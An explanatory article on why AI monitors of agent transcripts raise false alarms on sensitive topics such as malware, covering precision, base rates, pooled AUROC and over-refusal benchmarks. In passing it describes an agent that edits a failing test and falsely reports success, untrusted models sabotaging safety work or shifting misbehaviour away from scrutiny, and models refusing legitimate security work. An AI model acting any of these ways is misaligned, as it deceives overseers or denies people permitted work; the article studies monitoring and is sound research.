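# Topic-driven false alarms in AI monitors

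## What an AI monitor does and what a topic-driven false alarm is

An AI monitor scores another AI model's inputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm or misbehaviour. AI companies use monitors to check the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps by calling tools such as a command line or an email account. People review the cases a monitor flags, and some turn out to be harmless. Such a false alarm is topic-driven when the monitor flagged the case because of its subject or vocabulary, rather than what someone asked for or what the agent did. Security, biology and AI safety research are especially prone to these false alarms because routine work in these fields often uses the same words as accounts of attacks, pathogens and deceptive machines.

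### One case through the pipeline

Suppose that after a break-in, a company's responders recover a malicious program from a server and ask an AI agent to find out how it works. The agent unpacks the file, lists the addresses the program contacts, works out how it survives a restart and writes a rule for detecting other copies. A second agent with the same file points the program at a new address, alters it until antivirus software stops recognising it, and installs it on a machine without the owner's consent. The two agents' records might be hard to tell apart for the first dozen steps. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a shorter version of this contrast to argue that two jobs can share technical vocabulary but require opposite safety decisions.

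Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how AI companies review these transcripts. A separate model reads them and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged transcripts, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. They should clear the incident-response transcript and escalate the attack transcript to whoever can shut the agent down and investigate.

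This monitoring is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted. Other monitors intervene in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to break out of a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm from either kind of monitor takes up some of a reviewer's time, but one from a real-time monitor also stops legitimate work.

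*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) divides a monitor into three parts: the portion of the transcript it sees, the points at which it gives a score, and the function that produces the score. The paper's suspicion scores run from 1 to 10, and each is the average of several answers from the monitor. The developer sets a threshold, and a person reviews the cases that score above it. The threshold depends on the review budget, which is the number of flagged cases that people can examine in a given period.

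GovAI notes that companies worry a misaligned model could use its access to internal work to sabotage research into the risks it poses. If a developer cannot rule out that a capable model would misbehave on purpose, the model is *untrusted*, and the developer has little reason to rely on a copy of it as the monitor. The developer can instead use a *trusted* model, which it judges unlikely to misbehave on purpose. A trusted model is usually weaker, so it may understand less of what it reads.

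### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor has scored 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are harmful, and the developer has fixed a threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The **detection rate** (true positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The **false alarm rate** (false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for language-model monitors, reports a miss rate instead of a detection rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful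 cases that the monitor doesn't flag, which in this table would be 2 of 20, or 10%.

People often confuse the false alarm rate with precision. This monitor flags only one in twenty harmless cases, yet nearly three quarters of the cases it flags for review are harmless, and that share rises as harmful cases get rarer. If the team can review only 40 cases, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the monitor will probably miss some of the 18 harmful cases it now catches. Yang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they compared 22 language models as monitors. Across most of them, fewer misses came with more false alarms.

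Unlike everything in the table, the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless case in which the harmful case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random averages 0.5.

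How informative an AUROC is depends on the harmless cases in the test set. A monitor that could only recognise computer security as a subject would score close to 1 on a test set of cyberattacks and cookery questions, but about 0.5 if the harmful and harmless cases were all security work. Several of the experiments on topic-driven false alarms therefore use **matched pairs**, each consisting of a harmful and a harmless case on the same topic and in similar form.

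### Topic, vocabulary, action, intent and authorisation

Schwarz writes the correct label for a request as a function of three things:

H = h(T, I, C)

H is the label, harmful or harmless. T is the text of the request, I is the intent behind it, and C is the context, which includes the requester's role, the target and whether anyone has authorised the work. The formula doesn't specify how the three combine, but it shows that T alone may not determine H, and topic is only one aspect of T.

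In the running example, the topic is the same for both agents, a particular piece of malicious software, and so is most of the vocabulary, such as "payload", "persistence" and "command-and-control server". The requested action differs, because one agent has to explain the program and the other has to adapt it. Intent is what the requester hopes to achieve. Authorisation is whether the owner of the affected systems has permitted the work. A requester can have good intent without authorisation, as when a well-meaning researcher probes a stranger's server. An agent might also take a different action from the one requested, such as adapting the program when told to analyse it.

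Requests on the same topic can call for very different actions. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with four requests about one private Python codebase. Scanning it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for a standard list of web vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for whatever the scan finds contributes meaningfully, and finding live targets and running the exploit against them is close to a complete attack. A ban on the topic would treat the last three alike, and Linder and colleagues argue that such bans over-restrict legitimate defenders. They also oppose judging by intent, because a malicious user can disguise it and nobody can reliably deduce it from the request alone.

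*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a test. For each of 430 tasks built on vulnerable software, it asks models to explain a flaw, produce a minimal demonstration, and write a working exploit. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the explanation describes faulty error handling, the demonstration crashes the program, and a public exploit gives the attacker remote control of a server. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused every unsafe request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. These refusals came from the models doing the work, so they are indirect evidence about monitors.

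The line between safe and unsafe is less clear than those percentages suggest. This benchmark counts explanations as safe and exploits as unsafe, but security experts had to rate the demonstrations in between, using a four-level scale of how much work an attacker would still have to do. Two experts chose the same level in only 52.5% of comparisons, and they agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or unsafe in 82.4%. Specialists would therefore disagree about some of the cases a developer records as a monitor's false alarms.

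The effect of alarming words is hard to separate from the effect of topic. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from legitimate defence. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those that did not. They refused 34.3% of malware-analysis prompts and no log-analysis prompts. But alarming words and claims of authorisation together predicted refusals little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.572), while a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning predicted them much better (0.827). The models seem to have reacted to how close a prompt came to harmful material in meaning, which is nearer to topic than to wording. Rewriting a transcript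 to remove the alarming words might therefore help less than expected.

The study also found that models refused prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by stating that the writer was on the defending team, more often than prompts that did not (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the mention, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. A monitor reading a transcript faces a similar problem, since anyone can type that they have permission.

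The monitor therefore needs evidence of authorisation other than the requester's word. Anthropic advises outside organisations that test its models to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, meaning the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, so that it can alert a human when a run goes beyond them. Anthropic also has a verification programme for customers, whose "Defense Access" tier covers incident response and malware analysis. Both arrangements provide information about authorisation that the words *malicious program* do not contain.

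A real incident resembles the running example. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to analyse and first tried leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which necessarily contained real attack commands and payloads, so Hugging Face did the analysis with an openly downloadable model on its own machines. This is one company's account, and it concerns filters on a commercial service rather than monitors of agents. The failure still has the form this section describes, because the work was authorised and the action was harmless, but the subject was alarming.

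### What different monitors read

Most monitors of agents read text. Some are general-purpose language models with a prompt describing what to look for. Others are guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. A good policy separates topic from action. Under the sample cyber policy in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a monitor should block requests to deploy malware and allow incident response, forensics and penetration testing for clients. A monitor may still misapply the policy.

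How well a text monitor performs can depend heavily on what the developer asks it to judge. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email. In their harmful transcripts the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and in the harmless ones it reads the instruction and refuses. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation got an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, because both sets of transcripts contained alarming content. Monitors that judged the agent's action got 0.99. A language model simulated the agents' runs, so the test is cleaner than real work would be, but it provides direct evidence about monitors of agents, which is scarce.

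An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal state, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a request, instead of the text. In Schwarz's main version, the researcher records the internal state for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and a new request's score is how far its internal state lies along that direction. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the direction represents harm. If the harmful examples are mostly about weapons and hacking and the harmless ones mostly about everyday chores, the direction could just as well represent subject matter.

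Anomaly detectors model usual activity and flag departures from it, so they need no examples of harm. Some of the detectors in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), for example, learn only from normal agent records. What counts as unusual depends on the setting. Malware analysis would stand out at a firm whose agents mostly build web pages, but not at a security company. *Hodoscope* (2026) is a tool for finding odd behaviour in agents without a list of misbehaviours to search for. It summarises each action to remove the details of the task, then compares one group of agents with another. This should reduce the influence of subject matter if the summaries do leave it out.

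### Two claims to test

In the running example, with invented scores and a threshold of 6, the agent that analyses the malicious program gets a 7 and the agent that adapts it for an attack gets a 9. The monitor ranks these two cases correctly but sends both to a reviewer. A third agent, assigned to fix failing software, quietly edits the test so that the software appears to pass, then reports success. It gets a 3, so the monitor misses it. Raising the threshold to 8 would clear the malware analyst but still miss the dishonest repair, and a threshold low enough to catch that repair would also flag many innocent cases.

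The first claim is that monitors over-flag harmless work in sensitive fields, and that this takes up reviewers' time. A collection of false alarms from security teams is not enough to test it, because topic is real evidence up to a point. If attacks are more common in security transcripts than in cooking transcripts, a monitor should assign the security ones a higher initial suspicion score. Linder and colleagues similarly treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a possible sign of malice. Topic becomes a problem when it pushes the score over the threshold by itself, whatever the agent did. To show that this happens, an experimenter has to vary either the topic or the action while holding the other fixed.

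The second claim is that monitors under-flag misbehaviour in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues sort misbehaviour by how openly it shows. Violations of safety rules and permissions are usually explicit in the response. Specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the job, is more implicit, and they consider it the hardest category to collect and detect. Both problems could arise because a monitor's score depends too much on subject matter, but neither implies the other. A monitor could wrongly flag harmless text about malware and still detect doctored tests reliably. It could also miss a doctored test for reasons unrelated to topic, such as not understanding the code.

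## How false alarms on one topic use up the review budget

Two error rates and a base rate are enough to work out what share of a monitor's flags are real. Suppose a monitor scores N cases, and write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. There are bN harmful cases, of which the monitor flags dbN. There are (1 − b)N harmless cases, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. The precision is therefore

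precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, where the evidence is that the monitor flagged the case. Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

odds that a flag is real = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The first factor depends only on the work and the second only on the monitor. For the monitor in the earlier table, d/f was 18 (90% / 5%), which turned odds of 1 to 49 into 18 to 49, or a precision of 27%. If only one case in 1,000 were harmful, the odds would be 18 to 999, and under 2% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

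People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a flag by the monitor's accuracy and ignore how common harmful items are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out the consequences for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It imagines a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and suffer two break-ins, each leaving traces in 10 records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are harmful. If a detector catches every harmful record and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about a third of its alarms are still false. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces precision to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

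Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption, but several of the detectors reviewed in the paper had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the scenario allowed.

The same calculation applies to monitors of AI agents. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, tested a language-model monitor that detected 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. With 8.1% of runs rogue, 60% of its flags were correct. A monitor that matched fixed patterns detected 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its flags were correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a detector that is right about 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones. If 8% of cases were harmful, 44%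 of its flags would be correct.

Both base rates are stand-ins for how often models misbehave. StepShield uses the share of rogue runs in its own test set, and PreAct-Bench uses the share of malicious requests among user queries, which it acknowledges is a different quantity. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, the precision of StepShield's better monitor would be below 2% under the formula.

Precision also depends on what counts as a case, which Axelsson left open. Suppose a monitor scores each step of an agent's work, with a 1% false alarm rate per step, and flags the whole transcript if it flags any step. If its errors at different steps were independent, it would flag about 40% of harmless 50-step transcripts.

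### A week of transcripts with one sensitive topic

The f in the formula is an average over many kinds of harmless work, and the false-alarm rate can vary widely between them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this variation for detectors of agents that have obeyed a prompt injection. One detector, a simple statistical model of which tools an agent calls and how it uses them, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless work were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it resembled attacks.

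That detector doesn't read the content of the work, so the difference isn't a topic effect, but it shows that the mix of harmless cases can matter as much as the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar spread for AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 31% on another that included look-alikes. At a 2% base rate, the implied precision was 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second.

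In this invented example, a developer's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week, 5% of them on a sensitive topic such as malware, and the team can review about 1,000. The monitor's scores for harmless work on other topics follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sensitive topic adds 1.5 to a transcript's score, and misbehaviour adds 2. Misbehaviour is rare enough that nearly all flags are false alarms.

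With no topic effect, a monitor with a threshold of 2.32 flags about 1% of harmless transcripts and detects 37% of misbehaviour on every topic. These false alarms fill the review budget. If the topic effect is added and the threshold stays the same, ordinary work still produces about 960 false alarms, but those from the 5,000 sensitive transcripts rise from about 50 to more than 1,000. The team then has almost twice as many flags as it can read, so the developer raises the threshold to 2.65, which brings the total back to about 1,000.

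| Illustrative figures | Sensitive topic | Ordinary work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per week | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| False alarm rate at 2.65 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| False alarms per week | 625 | 382 | 1,007 |
| Share of false alarms | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| Detection rate at 2.65 | 80% | 26% | depends on where misbehaviour occurs |
| Detection rate with no topic effect | 37% | 37% | 37% |

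The sensitive topic makes up 5% of the traffic but takes about 62% of the reviews. That leaves fewer reviews for ordinary work, where the detection rate drops from 37% to 26% even though the scores of those transcripts have not changed. The agent in the earlier example, which quietly edits a failing test, is doing ordinary work. Detection on the sensitive topic rises to 80% because the extra 1.5 raises the scores of both harmful and harmless transcripts.

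A flag is also weaker evidence of misbehaviour on the sensitive topic. The ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate (d/f) is about 6.4 there and 64 in ordinary work, so a flag is a tenth as strong as evidence. If 100 transcripts a week were harmful and misbehaviour were equally common on every topic, about 1 in 160 flags on the sensitive topic would catch real misbehaviour, compared with about 1 in 17 flags on other topics.

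These results depend strongly on how much the topic raises scores. If it added 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the developer again set the threshold to fit the budget, sensitive work would take 15% of the reviews, and detection of misbehaviour in ordinary work would fall only to 36%. If it added 2.5, sensitive work would take 96% of the reviews, and that detection rate would fall to 9%. Real scores also won't follow exact bell curves, especially when a monitor gives whole numbers from 1 to 10. The percentages therefore don't predict how any real monitor would perform, but false alarms on one topic can reduce detection elsewhere whenever all work shares a threshold and reviews are limited.

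### When topic is legitimate evidence

Whether the topic effect does harm overall depends on where the misbehaviour is. Let s be the share of all misbehaviour that occurs in the sensitive 5% of transcripts. The topic-sensitive monitor then detects

0.80s + 0.26(1 − s)

of all misbehaviour. If misbehaviour is equally common on every topic, s is 5% and the monitor detects about 28%, well below the 37% it would detect without the topic effect. If half of all misbehaviour occurs on the sensitive topic, it detects 53%. The two monitors break even when s is about 21%, which means misbehaviour is about five times as common in sensitive work as elsewhere. Above that point, the topic-sensitive monitor catches more with the same number of reviews. A developer who knew of such a difference and ignored it would be repeating the base-rate fallacy one topic at a time.

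That is the case for letting topic count, but it doesn't settle how much it should count. Take a transcript that scores exactly 2.65. In ordinary work, misbehaviour is 27 times as likely as harmless activity to produce that score. On the sensitive topic, where 1.5 of the score comes from the subject, it is only 1.35 times as likely. The team gets the most from its reviews when transcripts at the threshold are equally likely to be harmful on both topics, since otherwise it could swap a weaker case for a stronger one. For that to hold here, the odds of misbehaviour must be about 20 times higher on the sensitive topic, because 27 / 1.35 = 20. In this model the best topic addition is

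ln(r) / 2

where r is the ratio of the odds of misbehaviour on the two topics, ln is the natural logarithm and 2 is the amount that misbehaviour adds to a score. At r = 20 this gives 1.5, and about half of all misbehaviour would be in the sensitive 5%. At r = 5 it gives 0.8. A monitor with that smaller addition would detect about 40% of misbehaviour, when adding 1.5 or adding nothing would both detect about 37%.

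Topic is thus a legitimate prior (a starting estimate made before looking at what the agent did) to the extent that its effect on the score matches a real difference in how often misbehaviour occurs. Any effect beyond that is bias, so a monitor can be biased even on a topic that really is riskier, for example by treating the risk as 20 times higher when it is only twice as high.

Research on risk scores for people has addressed a similar problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing for every group. For example, defendants who get a 7 should reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. If misbehaviour were equally common on every topic, the monitor in the example would fail this test, since the same score would mean much less risk in sensitive work. But calibration isn't enough, because a score that gives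 everyone in a group the group's average risk is calibrated yet ignores the differences between them. The paper compares this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. Similarly, a monitor that gave every malware transcript the true average risk of malware work would have an accurate prior but wouldn't help reviewers choose which transcript to read.

A difference in false alarm rates is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness, because if a decision-maker has already set each threshold according to the interests at stake, moving the thresholds to equalise the rates increases the total harm from errors. By that reasoning, the gap between 12.5% and 0.4% doesn't prove that the example's monitor is biased, and the developer also needs to know the base rates.

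The share of misbehaviour that occurs on the sensitive topic is hard to estimate from the monitor's own results. Suppose the true share is 10%. The monitor detects 80% of misbehaviour on that topic and 26% elsewhere, so 26% of the cases that reviewers confirm will be on the sensitive topic. A developer who mistook that figure for the true share would see that it exceeded the 21% break-even point and conclude that the topic effect was increasing detections, when it was actually reducing them. A fair estimate requires people to review a random sample that includes unflagged transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one harmful case, so the estimate takes a lot of reading. It may also go out of date, because an untrusted model that learned which work attracts scrutiny could sabotage other work instead.

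Severity can change the answer even when base rates are equal. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the standard rule for acting on a probability of harm. A monitor should flag a case when that probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful transcript is as bad as wasting 1,000 reviews, the threshold for review is about 0.1%, so a group of flags can be worth reading even if only 1 in 160 is real. The threshold should be lower when a miss would be worse, as with a possible step towards a biological weapon compared with a possible breach of coding rules. In the worked example, relative severity multiplies r. An addition of 1.5 would be right if misbehaviour were equally common on both topics but a miss on the sensitive one were 20 times as bad, or if misbehaviour were twice as common on the sensitive topic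 and a miss ten times as bad. If misbehaviour is equally common on both, a miss on the sensitive topic has to be about five times as bad before the topic effect is better than none.

The risk of severe harm supports extra scrutiny only where that harm could happen. A biology agent that formats a bibliography uses the same vocabulary as one that designs an experiment, but its work isn't worth reviewing just because missing a dangerous experiment would be serious. Severity judgments are also easier to check when developers make them openly, for instance by setting separate thresholds for each topic, than when they mix them into a suspicion score.

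The cost rule only works with real probabilities, and a monitor's confidence scores may not be accurate ones. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust a threshold when the mix of cases in deployment differs from the mix in training. Suppose developers train a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, and its scores are well calibrated for that mix. If they deploy it where one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, and a transcript must score 99.9% before it is as likely to be harmful as harmless.

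### How a high AUROC can hide poor discrimination within a topic

In the worked example, the monitor's AUROC is 0.92 both within the sensitive topic and within ordinary work. The pooled AUROC, which covers all transcripts together, is 0.91 if misbehaviour is equally common on every topic and 0.95 if half of it is on the sensitive one. These are all respectable numbers, but the developer couldn't tell from them that most of the reviews go to 5% of the traffic.

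A formula from Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, explains why. The two cases in each pair that AUROC compares may be on different topics, so the pooled figure is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = sum over all topics i and j of p(i) × q(j) × A(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of harmful cases on topic i, q(j) is the share of harmless cases on topic j, and A(i, j) is the probability that a random harmful case on topic i scores above a random harmless case on topic j. When i and j are the same, A is the within-topic AUROC. In the example, a harmful sensitive transcript outscores a harmless ordinary one 99% of the time, but a harmful ordinary transcript outscores a harmless sensitive one only 64% of the time. Topic-driven false alarms appear in the second comparison, whose weight can't exceed 5% because only 5% of harmless transcripts are on the sensitive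 topic.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting such comparisons separately. Borkan and colleagues studied classifiers that detect abusive comments, which tend to give high scores to harmless comments that mention a frequently attacked group. If harmful comments from the rest of the data often score below harmless comments about the group, many thresholds will produce false alarms about that group. They add that a difference in scores between groups isn't always a harmful bias, which fits the argument about priors.

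The monitor described earlier, which detects only the topic, can still have a high pooled AUROC. Suppose it gives every sensitive transcript a 1 and every other transcript a 0, and that in an invented test set, 90% of the harmful transcripts and 10% of the harmless ones are on the sensitive topic. Pair each harmful transcript with each harmless one. In 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), only the harmful transcript is sensitive, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In 1% (0.1 × 0.1), only the harmless transcript is sensitive, so it ranks them the wrong way round. The other 18% are same-topic pairs, which tie and count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, while the AUROC within each topic is 0.5.

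A similar problem occurs in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues found that a rule that only looks for five fixed attack phrases separates hijacked runs from harmless ones, which contain no attack, with an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the harmless ones, but they also occur in 94.7% of the runs where an attack failed. If the rule had to separate hijacked runs from failed attacks, its AUROC would be about 0.52, because it detects attacks whether or not the agent obeyed them.

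Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured a similar gap in predicting from the first few words of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a mathematics problem. A reconstruction of a published predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but scored 0.496, which is chance, among attempts at the same problem, so it was mostly detecting which problems were hard. Bulut also points out that a data set with one attempt per problem contains no same-problem pairs. A monitor's test set has the same flaw if its harmful and harmless cases never share a topic.

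Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) reports simulations in which pooling raised the AUROC when the group with higher scores also had more true cases, and lowered it when that group had fewer. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a score ranks every harmful case above every harmless one within each group, but otherwise orders cases by group. With ten equally large groups, each half harmful, the pooled AUROC is only 0.55.

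Even within a topic, AUROC averages over thresholds that would produce more false alarms than any review team could handle. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, a guard model, had an AUROC of 0.939 on requests but detected only 30% of the harmful ones at a false alarm rate of 1%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that used AI agents' internal states had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of its targets with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. At 100,000 transcripts a week, that rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms a week.

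Reporting AUROC separately for each topic would reveal the monitor that reacts only to subject matter, but not the one in the worked example, which scores 0.92 on both topics. Movahhedrad and colleagues note that averaging within-group figures is appropriate when people use the rankings only within each group. A team with a single review queue ranks malware analysis against web development, so it also needs the false alarm rate for each topic at the threshold it uses.

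## Tests of text classifiers and language-model monitors on harmless alarming text

The worked example assumed that a sensitive topic adds 1.5 to a transcript's suspicion score. Only experiments can show how much it adds for a real monitor. The earliest relevant experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and tested classifiers of abusive comments, not monitors of AI agents. They show why a harmless word can raise a score.

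### How a word becomes a shortcut

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*). The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced the error to their data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

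Those two figures show the size of the problem. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share of the training data was toxic, "gay" appeared in about 0.23% of the non-toxic comments and was about 13 times as common in toxic ones. By Bayes' rule, a comment containing the word then had a 58% chance of being toxic. A classifier that flagged every such comment would be right more often than wrong on its training data, but would also flag every harmless sentence containing the word.

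Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. If a word is common in the harmful examples and rare in the harmless ones, giving it a high weight removes many errors, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Only harmless examples that contain the word push that weight down, and the data has few of them. The word becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Dixon and colleagues note that their neural network could use context, but too few of the examples required it.

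Testing on held-out comments didn't reveal the problem. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, presumably because those comments came from the same source as the training data and had the same imbalance, so the shortcut worked there too. To expose the shortcut, the researchers inserted different identity words into sentence templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". Only the identity word changes, so any difference in false alarm rates must come from that word.

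Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed in *Detection of Abusive Language* that the way researchers collect harmful examples can teach a classifier to treat a whole subject as a sign of harm. At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample contains few abusive examples. Some researchers therefore searched for subjects that attract abuse. One widely used dataset of 16,165 tweets included many about women as football commentators, a subject that often drew sexist remarks. In that dataset, words such as "football" and "announcer" occurred almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

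Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 randomly chosen new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. More than nine in ten of the flags were therefore false, and the classifier wrongly flagged at least 68% of the tweets that were not abusive.

The same shortcut had inflated the classifier's score on its own dataset. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale up to 100, was 80.5 on tweets from that dataset and between 53 and 62 on five others. Deleting 25 topic words lowered the first score to 74.7. The researchers suspect that the classifier had caught some of the subtler abuse, which contains no abusive words, only because "football" or "sport" was in the tweet. If so, the shortcut that makes it over-flag one topic would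 also make it miss similar abuse on other topics.

A classifier could score well by recognising how particular people wrote, as well as by relying on subject. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones.

A developer who trains a monitor of AI agents has the same sampling problem. Real misbehaviour is rare, so the developer has to stage it or look for it where it is likely. If most of the harmful transcripts come from hacking exercises and most of the harmless ones from routine programming, the word "exploit" could become associated with misbehaviour, as "football" was with abuse in the tweets. The comparison is limited, though, because these early classifiers learned about abuse from a single dataset, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of harmless text about hacking, football and gay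 people before anyone uses it as a monitor.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Researchers have tested language models for similar problems by writing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counting how many a chat model refuses. Refusals are only indirect evidence about monitors, but refusing and monitoring both require judging whether text is harmful.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings, some a figure of speech, and some a violent word in a safe setting such as a video game. The researchers also made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts, for example changing a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) into one about killing a person. Without the counterparts, a model that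 answered everything would get a perfect score.

Llama 2, an openly downloadable model from Meta, refused the most harmless questions. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), it fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A small model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it also fully refused only 23.5% of the harmful ones. Adding a safety instruction raised those rates to 9.6% and 87.5%.

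Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", their term for the word shortcut. They couldn't check this against the training data because the companies had not released it. One of their results also fits the explanation poorly. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed a violent act in a safe setting, yet its replies mostly showed that it had recognised the setting. When asked about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*, it declined to give such instructions for a video game or for real life. That looks more like an overly broad rule than a misread word. A more capable monitor should misread fewer words, but it could still apply a bad rule consistently.

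By 2024, this test was largely too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all 250 questions properly, and they built a larger, harder test. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrite each as five harmless prompts that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. The process produced 80,000 prompts, including "What are some legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered?"

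The voting step is also a small test of language models as monitors. Cui and colleagues noticed that their judges were oversensitive to certain keywords and rejected some prompts that usually led to safe answers. To work around this, they generated answers to those prompts with an unrestricted model and had the judges assess the answers instead. Compared with expert labels, the judges wrongly rejected 4% of the harmless prompts and passed 16% of the harmful ones. The researchers also tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because its verdicts were too conservative.

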